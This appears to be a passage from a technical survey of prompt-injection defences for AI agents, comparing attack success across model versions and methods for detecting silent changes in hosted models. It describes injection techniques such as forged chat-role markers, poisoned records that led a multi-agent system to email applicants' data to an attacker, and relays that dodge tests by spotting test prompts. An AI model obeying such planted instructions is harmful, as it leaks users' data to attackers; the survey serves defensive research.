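Errors in labels and policies undermine the guarantee without any visible failure. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels can also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes or whether an action is blocked.

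Labels can disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, with no data policies enabled, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent received the records from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as a trusted user's instruction, so its planner read the injection hidden in the records and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The data leaked even though each agent kept to its own plan. The problem was rare on a larger benchmark, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

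A policy may also be a poor fit for its setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. On 200 cases for each of five models, neither adaptation measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL. Part of the difficulty is probably that a shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that is both narrow and useful.

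Finally, a person can approve a harmful action. CaMeL handles a blocked but useful action by asking the user. Costa and colleagues and Narisetty and colleagues both warn that people who receive many such requests start approving them by habit, but neither group measured this. The concern is plausible in the invoice example, because someone who wants a bill paid has little reason to question an unfamiliar account number. The low success rates of the adaptive attacks on Progent come from tests that simulated a user who approves requests automatically. Careless approval therefore doesn't necessarily remove all the protection, at least where the attack must also persuade the agent.

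### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite with its policy checks off and then on, repeating each of the suite's 16 user tasks three times without an attack. With the checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 with either model, a drop of nearly half. Sixteen tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the 95% interval around the completion rate with checks on is about 27 percentage points either way. But the identical score for both models suggests that the policies, more than the models' mistakes, limited how many tasks CaMeL completed.

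The checks prevented few attacks in this test. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them. About two-thirds of the task-attack pairs needed an action that the plan would never contain, so isolating the planner was generally enough to stop them. The test therefore understates how useful the checks are against an attacker who studies the system, because such an attacker would concentrate on altering values in permitted actions, which only the checks can prevent.

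CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop in task completion. Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with CaMeL using nearly three times as many tokens. The developers used OpenAI's o3 model and did not limit their test to the banking suite, so their result does not directly contradict the later one.

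Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner was subject to the same policies. Averaged over the four suites, the basic planner completed about 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES recovers some of the tasks lost to the policies, but an operator who replaced an unprotected agent with it would still see about 40% fewer tasks completed.

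Defences reduce task completion more when tasks are open-ended. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, found that every defence it compared on GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. Ma and colleagues ran Progent on the same benchmark, and it reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not run CaMeL, because it needs extensive policies for each suite, but they report that in *AgentDyn*'s own tests CaMeL completed no tasks and no attack succeeded.

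The loss may not be inherent in the approach. ROPE, which checks only the origin of sensitive arguments, completed 43.3% of the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adaptive attacks against it succeeded less than 3% of the time. Several of ROPE's testers also designed it, so an independent test would be useful. With both systems' checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL. Part of that gain comes from endorsement, which also allowed the two successful attacks.

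### Why the designers accept the cost

Costa and colleagues argue that detectors and training only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that critical applications, such as those in banking and medicine, need a guarantee. In their tests, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on. They deliberately limited their proof to direct flows of secret data, because preventing every indirect flow as well would essentially mean barring the agent from any publicly visible action once it had used a tool that can read secrets.

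The strength of the proof differs between systems. FIDES has a mathematical model of its planning loop. Garby and colleagues say that CaMeL has no comparable proof. They wrote LLMbda partly to supply one, and they had a computer check it.

Stronger models should reduce some of the performance loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also helped design CaMeL, found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models improved. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1, which made better use of variables. But a better planner cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. Nothing in the bill distinguishes the supplier's account number from the attacker's, so a system that relies on the bill has to pay both or block both. To pay only the supplier, the system has to check the number against a source that the attacker cannot edit,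 such as a list of approved payees, which somebody has to keep accurate.

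## How susceptibility moves from one model version to the next

Changing the model can change an application's susceptibility to prompt injection, even if its prompts, tools and policies stay the same. Developers retire old models, and operators move to newer ones that are cheaper or more capable. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, ran the same injection tests on four models in June. In one test, the injection took over the task in 97% of trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% on GPT-4o mini, 96% on GPT-4.1 mini and 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator who replaced GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-4.1 mini would have made the application considerably easier to hijack with this injection.

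### An upgrade that made injection easier

Many applications build each prompt from a template, a fixed text with a slot for outside material such as a customer's support ticket. Rashidi used Handlebars, a popular template program that can insert the material unchanged or escape it first. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets, to prevent attacks on browsers. Rashidi tested whether escaping also protects a language model.

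Each of the 16 scenarios had a legitimate task, a slot that the attacker controlled, and a developer's instruction containing a secret. One injection told the model to abandon the task and print a marker word, and another told it to reveal the secret. Rashidi wrote the injections in seven forms. One was a bare instruction, and the other six imitated formats that chat software uses to mark where each speaker's message begins, so the planted text looked like a new message with more authority.

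Rashidi combined every scenario, form and goal with both ways of inserting the text, which gave 448 prompts, and added 32 without an injection. Running all 480 three times on each of four models took 5,760 trials and cost $1.63. The prompts without an injection never produced a marker word or a secret. Each takeover rate above comes from 336 trials, but these are three runs of the same 112 prompts with randomness set to its minimum, so they amount to little more than 112 separate tests.

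The table shows how often the injection took over the task on the two models that matter for the upgrade.

| Form of the injection | GPT-4o mini, unescaped | GPT-4o mini, escaped | GPT-4.1 mini, unescaped | GPT-4.1 mini, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Speaker labels | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 2 chat format | 33% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
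| ChatML, an OpenAI chat format | 15% | 10% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama 3 chat format | 56% | 12% | 100% | 94% |
| XML tags | 94% | 75% | 100% | 94% |
| All forms | 68% | 54% | 96% | 94% |

On GPT-4o mini, escaping lowered the overall rate by 14 percentage points and stopped the Llama 2 form completely. On GPT-4.1 mini, it lowered the rate by 2 points, which could be chance. On both models, the escaping code broke the markers that contain angle brackets, left Markdown headings and speaker labels untouched, and kept the instruction readable in every form. GPT-4.1 mini followed a bare instruction every time, so breaking some of the markers made little difference. The upgrade would also have raised the share of trials in which the model revealed the secret, from 13% to 35% without escaping and from 13% to 29% with it.

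A deployer's own test might have missed most of this if it covered only one form of the attack. Attack success rose from 15% to 88% with the ChatML form but fell from 100% to 96% with speaker labels, so a deployer who tested only speaker labels would have concluded that the new model was slightly safer.

Rashidi sent each filled template as a single user message, so models trained to rank a developer's message above a user's could not apply that ranking. Some models are trained this way, and an application that sends the two messages separately could get quite different rates. Haiku's 0% applies only to fixed texts. The comparison between the two GPT models is still fair because both received identical prompts, and it supports Rashidi's conclusion that a model's release date did not predict its resistance.

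### Claude and GPT versions on the same tests

All four of those models are now old. Anthropic's system cards have the most detailed record for recent models. VentureBeat pointed out that the Opus 4.8 card separates injection results by type of work, which other developers' cards do not.

In the table below, the Claude rows show the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded without added safeguards. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, ran the coding and computer-use tests. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them, found the browser attacks. The GPT row shows the success rate within fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

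| Older and newer version | Test | With extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | Coding | 2.34% → 7.03% | 10.43% → 17.44% |
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 0.46% → 7.14% | 0.39% → 6.21% |
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | Browser | 40.0% → 31.5% | 41.1% → 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Coding | 7.03% → 0.56% | 17.44% → 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Computer use | 7.14% → 0.54% | 6.21% → 0.39% |
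| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Browser | 31.5% → 3.70% | 17.8% → 4.30% |
| Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Coding | 12.71% → 0.31% | 45.26% → 0.29% |
| Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 12.0% → 2.25% | 14.4% → 6.04% |
| Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Browser | 50.7% → 0.93% | 47.3% → 1.01% |
| Mythos Preview → Mythos 5 | Coding | 0.0% → 0.45% | not given |
| Mythos Preview → Mythos 5 | Computer use | 0.43% → 0.82% | not given |
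| Mythos Preview → Mythos 5 | Browser | 5.9% → 29.7% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, fifteen attempts | 20.8% → 20.0% | not given |

The Sonnet and Mythos rows combine figures from two cards, one for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5. Both cards give identical figures for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the attacks stayed the same.

Opus 4.8 was easier to inject than Opus 4.7 in coding and computer use. The increase was larger in computer use, at about fifteenfold with extended thinking. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios. Within 200 attempts, Shade broke one scenario against Opus 4.7 and seven scenarios against Opus 4.8. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

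Whether Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in coding depends on how many tries the attacker gets. With thinking on, the success rate per attempt tripled. But within 200 attempts, Shade broke 24 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 23 against Opus 4.8. The upgrade would therefore greatly help an attacker who sends one injection to each victim, but make little difference to one who can keep trying.

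The largest rise in percentage points was in the Mythos line, where the number of browser-test scenarios with at least one successful attack went from 18 to 71 out of 129. The two cards describe the test slightly differently, with the later one specifying that the models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks. But the Opus 4.8 rates are identical in both cards, so a change in set-up is unlikely to explain a rise this large. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no browser attack succeeded against Mythos 5, so a customer using them might not have noticed any difference.

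Attack success rates fell sharply in most of the other updates. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, and attacks succeeded far less often in every test except computer use without thinking, where the success rate fell by a little over half. Opus 5 reversed the rises in Opus 4.8. Among recent Gemini models, each newer release also resisted the swarm of attacking agents better.

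Some updates made no measurable difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured the same rate, 13.8%, for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Better safeguards made much more difference in that test than a newer model, cutting the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% with the old safeguards to 1.9%.

### Why old attacks flatter new models

Two cards may use the same name for different tests, so a worse result in the later card does not necessarily mean that security declined. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts by Shade, Gray Swan's attacker, when working as a coding agent. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade because the old one could no longer beat Anthropic's latest models, and the new version broke Opus 4.8 in more than half the coding scenarios. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these results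 with those in earlier cards.

Using the same attacks on both versions creates a different problem, because the attacks usually come from tests on the older one. The red-teamers found the browser attacks by working against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on the other models. Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. A newer model may therefore score better partly because nobody has yet searched for its particular weaknesses.

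Google DeepMind researchers found that testing a new model only with attacks designed for its predecessor can make it look more robust than it is. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,799 prompts with injections designed for Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers designed new attacks for Gemini 2.5, the best of them succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

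A rise in susceptibility is therefore more convincing than a fall of the same size. The browser attacks worked five times as often on Mythos 5 as on Mythos Preview, although they were no better suited to Mythos 5. By contrast, the improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the browser test is doubtful, because the red-teamers had designed the attacks for Opus 4.7.

### Changes in the thinking setting

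Turning extended thinking on or off can matter as much as changing the version. In the coding test, turning it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.7 from 2.34% to 10.43%. Upgrading to Opus 4.8 with thinking left on caused a smaller increase. An operator who both upgraded and turned thinking off would have seen the rate rise from 2.34% to 17.44%.

Thinking does not always make a model more resistant to injection. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it, whereas for Opus 4.7 the two rates were almost equal. For Opus 5, thinking made little difference in any of the three tests. For Sonnet 5, it made almost no difference in coding, but in computer use attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time with thinking and 6.04% without it. An operator who finds that thinking protects one model could therefore be wrong to assume that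 it protects the next.

### What changes inside the model

A developer can accept more successful injections to get fewer false alarms. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often than its predecessor and interrupts legitimate tasks less. It acknowledges the slight regression in coding but considers the new balance between robustness and false positives better. That may well be true for many customers, but one whose agent regularly reads hostile email might prefer the old balance and cannot keep it after upgrading.

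The same change may have made the model less cautious in general. In a separate test of harmful requests from users, Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of malicious computer-use tasks, down from 89.29% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes most of the drop to the model's greater tendency to start a task without examining its possible harm. The injection rate also rose most in computer use. The link is weak, though, because in coding Opus 4.8 refused more malicious requests than Opus 4.7 but was still easier to inject.

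Better instruction following may also make a newer version more susceptible. Shi and colleagues tested successive Gemini versions from early 2024 and found that robustness did not improve along with general ability. Occasionally a version that followed instructions better was easier to attack. An injection is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow the attacker's more reliably, unless training has taught it which ones to ignore. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why attacks written in ordinary language remained effective against it. They also warn against treating a model as secure when it is merely too weak to carry out the attacker's task.

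GPT-4.1 mini fits this explanation, since it followed the bare instruction in 100% of trials, compared with 88% for GPT-4o mini. But Rashidi did not measure how well the two models followed legitimate instructions. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show that a newer model can be both more capable and much harder to inject.

Message formats may explain more of the difference between the two GPT models. GPT-4o mini followed a bare injection 88% of the time, but only 15% of the time when forged ChatML markers surrounded it. Rashidi infers that this model does not treat such markers as authoritative when they appear inside a message. GPT-4.1 mini followed 88% of the same injections. Either it does not discount the markers in this way, or it follows injected instructions so readily that discounting them makes no difference. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the two models' training differs in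 many ways that outsiders cannot see.

The effect of a format could also be larger in other systems. In Rashidi's test, the forged markers reached the models as ordinary text, but some software that runs models locally would convert them into real control tokens. A surviving marker would then look exactly like a genuine change of speaker. An operator who changes both the model and the software around it may therefore change two sources of risk at once.

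### Prompts and detectors fitted to the old model

Developers often add sentences to a prompt to correct a weakness in one model, and the next model may not need them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to add a reminder to each file it read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic first removed the reminder for models where it made no measurable difference. By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had concluded that the reminder no longer helped any model in Claude Code and removed it entirely. The newer models had made that reminder unnecessary, whereas escaping stopped working on GPT-4.1 mini while the application still needed the protection.

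Other additions remain effective on the next model version. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the untrusted text that told the model not to reveal private information. In one scenario, where the agent could create calendar events, the warning cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning has a serious practical drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

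Anthropic's probes are tied more closely to a particular model, because they are small detectors trained to read that model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic reports in the same card that, in the coding tests with thinking on, probes lowered the rate of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5. These rates are small and come from a few scenarios, so they are only weak evidence that the benefit differs between models.

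With safeguards and thinking on in both versions, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7 on two of the three surfaces tested. The rate was 2.09% compared with 0.43% in coding, and 5.11% compared with 0.61% in computer use. Browser attacks succeeded less often, at 0.5% compared with 4.2%. These results only partly support Anthropic's claim, in its summary of the Opus 4.8 results, that added safeguards bring the system into line with Opus 4.7.

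A detector can also change while the model stays the same. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) list cheap, independent updates among the advantages of guard models, a class that includes Llama Prompt Guard. But an update that catches newer attacks may miss some that the earlier version caught.

### CounterSteer, a defence refitted for each model

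Some defences must be rebuilt before they can be used on another model. In September, *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) presented one that changes the model's internal calculations while it reads a tool result. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Russinovich collected pairs of cases that were identical except for whether the model followed an injected instruction. He averaged these numbers for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, d, associated with obeying text from a tool.

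At a few chosen layers, CounterSteer moves every token of a tool result away from that direction. It replaces the token's representation h with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the usual spread of the representations along d, and α, the dose, sets how far to move them. The rest of the formula restores h to its original length, so the edit changes only its direction. CounterSteer treats harmless and malicious tool results alike, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

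The direction, layers and dose must be found separately for each model. CounterSteer acts at layers 12, 16 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b, layers 8, 20 and 32 of Qwen3-30B, and layers 4, 28 and 36 of Gemma-4-31B. Doses are not comparable between models. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich got good results by adding a second direction, which separates a user's text from a tool's, but on Qwen3-30B he used only the first direction.

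To check whether each candidate direction causes obedience or merely accompanies it, Russinovich tested whether subtracting it made the model follow fewer injections and whether adding it made the model follow more. He rejected most candidates. Four of the five models passed both tests. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, which already followed every injection in that test, so adding the direction could not raise the rate. He then checked that the edited model still carried out its tasks.

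Once fitted, CounterSteer reduced attack success on held-out cases from 21–100% across the five models to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their ordinary performance, although they lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the edited text. Against the adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues built for AutoDojo, CounterSteer reduced attack success from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. It was less effective when the injection changed a value in a legitimate action, such as the account number on a bill.

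The study compared five models from different developers and did not follow any one model through an update. It shows that the settings differ between models, but not how quickly an old setting becomes less useful after a small change to the weights. A minor update might leave the direction mostly intact. The full procedure took one day for Llama-3.1-8B, so refitting can be fairly quick. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider.

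### Updates made to reduce susceptibility

Gemini 2.5 is a well-documented example of an update meant to make injection harder. Shi and colleagues generated conversations in which an agent used tools and handled private information, then added injections that had worked against earlier models. For each successful injection, they produced a response in which the model ignored the attacker and completed the user's task. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

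They then attacked Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 with three adaptive methods, without any defences outside the model. They tried to make an agent send out a user's passport number. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
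|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell in every row, by an average of 47 percentage points. For two of the three methods, it fell more with the calendar tool than with the email tool, so the model had learned a defence that was not specific to email. For the third, TAP, success with the calendar tool fell only slightly. Shi and colleagues used the same attack methods in training and testing, and they acknowledge that it is unknown how well the training protects against other methods.

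The training did not visibly reduce the model's general ability. At its release, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence against the common belief that training a model to resist attacks must make it less useful.

OpenAI's GPT-Red takes the idea further by training the attacking model alongside the defending ones, so the attacks change as the defenders improve. The gains were large in OpenAI's own tests. For example, the success rate of one class of attack fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

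On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may already have had some of the same training, which would make the step to Sol look smaller. Another possibility is that practice against GPT-Red mainly teaches a model to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. An operator moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol would have gained little extra protection against the attacks in that benchmark, and moving to Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 release, would have more than doubled the attack success rate within fifteen attempts.

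## Detecting an unannounced change in a hosted model

Operators can retest an application after a model update only if they know about the update. The Claude, GPT and Gemini versions compared so far all had separate names. But a provider can change a hosted model while keeping the model's name, and operators see only the responses.

### What a version name fixes

A snapshot's name usually includes a date or version number, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias usually leaves the date out, so the provider can point it to a newer snapshot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, observe that providers typically offer version-pinned endpoints (addresses where applications send requests), which signal that the model will stay the same. Developers rely on this to avoid regressions, and regulators may assess a model once and assume it stays in service.

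A hosted model's stability depends on its weights, how long the provider serves them, and the software and hardware that run them. A provider's promise about one of these doesn't cover the others.

Retiring a hosted model can disrupt a test, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes a test of whether models attempt harmful persuasion. During the research, the Gemini endpoints on Google's Vertex AI service changed twice as Google released new versions and deprecated earlier ones. The paper compares the versions released on 25 March, 6 May and 17 June 2025. The May version attempted persuasion very often on extreme topics. In two categories, one of them physical violence, the June version did so about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. The researchers had reported the problem to Google and take some credit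 for the improvement. Each version had its own date, so the changes were not hidden, but a team that had tested only the May version would have had results for a model that was about to be replaced.

A model name that looks fixed can also lead to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's public changelog recorded the switch. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have missed it.

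The serving system can change a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. The same paper cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and took weeks to detect.

### Measured shifts between versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit in which twelve hosted models each graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the average score shifted by more than chance would explain. The average rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The smallest shift was a fall of 19 points, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

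These were changes between separately named models, so the audit did not catch a silent replacement. It also could not separate changes in the models from changes in the serving system, because Amazon's Bedrock platform hosted all twelve models and Sunkavalli could observe only the combined effect. Several of the model names were aliases, so the audit also had every model grade a fixed set of twelve essays at intervals. Midway through the study, all twelve requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were refused, which showed that the model had become unavailable.

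A second study from August looked at individual answers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined six updates to open-weight models, aiming to predict which multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions the old version would answer correctly and the new one would get wrong. Possible warning signs included low confidence by the new model in its answers and a large difference between the two versions' probabilities.

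Confidence was the best predictor of regressions on multiple-choice questions, while differences in probability helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. Confidence was much less useful without an answer key. On one multiple-choice benchmark, its score for ranking regressions fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples Sheng and Lu describe.

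Neither study measured prompt injection, so it is unknown whether injection regressions are equally hard to predict. Most of the signals also need access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. For now, an operator has no sound basis for running only the injection tests that seem likely to regress.

### Detecting a change from token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a method called logprob tracking. The monitor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. It repeats the request several times in each of two periods.

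The values vary even when the model has not changed, because a server processes each request alongside others and may send successive requests to different processors. An exact comparison would therefore raise constant false alarms. The monitor instead averages the log probability of each token i over each period, giving aᵢ and bᵢ, and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, summed over the n tokens observed.

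The monitor then shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and recalculates S after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, it reports a change.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They scored each test on how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, and counted 0.9 as good performance. Logprob tracking reached this score when as little as 1/1,024 of a model's weights had been removed. Model Equality Testing, an earlier method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that compares longer responses, reached it only when half the weights had been removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

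The main drawback is availability. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Detecting a change from the output alone

The 2026 study introduced B3IT, which needs only the first token of each response. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by δ in the model's raw scores, its probability is

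P = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

When the tokens tie, δ is zero and each appears half the time. If a small change to the model gives the first token a lead of 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears.

B3IT sends random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different outputs as test prompts. It records 50 responses to each of five prompts as a reference, and each later check takes three new responses per prompt. If a prompt had two equally likely outputs, its three responses would all match by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt would be unreliable. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

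The table gives each method's accuracy on the same scale and the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices. The two studies used different sets of models, so accuracy can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
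| 2026 | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

Logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, since their confidence intervals overlap in the 2025 study, but it is far cheaper. B3IT costs more but works on more services. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the monitor couldn't see the first token.

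Other tests compare larger samples of text. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features in responses from two periods, using a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov). According to the paper, the test can also detect changes in output caused by subtle prompt injection. An operator who ran such a test on live traffic might therefore mistake an attack for a model update.

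A provider may also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents, and a few minutes of local computing. Honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways, so a useful test has to tolerate harmless differences. *API-TAIL* met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a dishonest relay (a company that passes requests on to a model) may cheat by recognising test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. The paper's method tests each prompt separately and then combines the results, so evidence from the few prompts the relay fails to recognise still counts.

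### Changes found in live services

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

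The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the average rate would have produced about six over the same monitoring time. This is good evidence that those endpoints were more stable than most. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed nothing, because the researchers counted only large shifts, at least twelve standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. Microsoft's Azure had two suspected changes on four endpoints, and one of the changes involved GPT-4o.

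The B3IT team checked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog lists one of these, the Mistral switch, but the other seven have no direct confirmation.

A detected change could come from new weights, a revised system prompt or different hardware. These tests don't identify the cause or show whether injection has become easier. They may also miss some changes that matter for injection. For example, if a provider weakened a separate detector that scans documents for injections, the model's response to a test prompt such as the letter "x" would probably stay the same.

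### How many injection tests a comparison needs

Suppose a model follows 2% of the injections in a test suite, and the operator wants to know if a new version follows 4%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real increase. The number of cases needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

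where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new attack success rates. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 1,140, so testing both versions takes about 2,280 runs. The number depends heavily on the rates.

| Old rate | New rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 96% | 26 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |

The first row uses the rates Rashidi measured for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. A small suite would have detected that regression, but most suites are too small to detect a doubling of the failure rate in a model that rarely fails.

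Detecting a change takes far fewer cases with essay scores than with injection tests. In Sunkavalli's audit, comparing both versions' scores on the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Every essay's score can move a little when a model changes, whereas injection attacks usually fail against both versions.

The 1,140 cases must also be independent. Running 40 scenarios 30 times each gives 1,200 results, but runs of the same scenario tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the results carry only as much information as about 176 independent cases (1,200 / (1 + 29 × 0.2)). Adding scenarios therefore helps much more than repeating existing ones.

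A perfect score on a small suite is weak evidence. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent cases, the true attack success rate p could still be about 3%, because the chance of that result, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, is 5% when p is 2.95%. To lower this 95% upper confidence limit to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 cases without a success.

### Comparing the same cases on both versions

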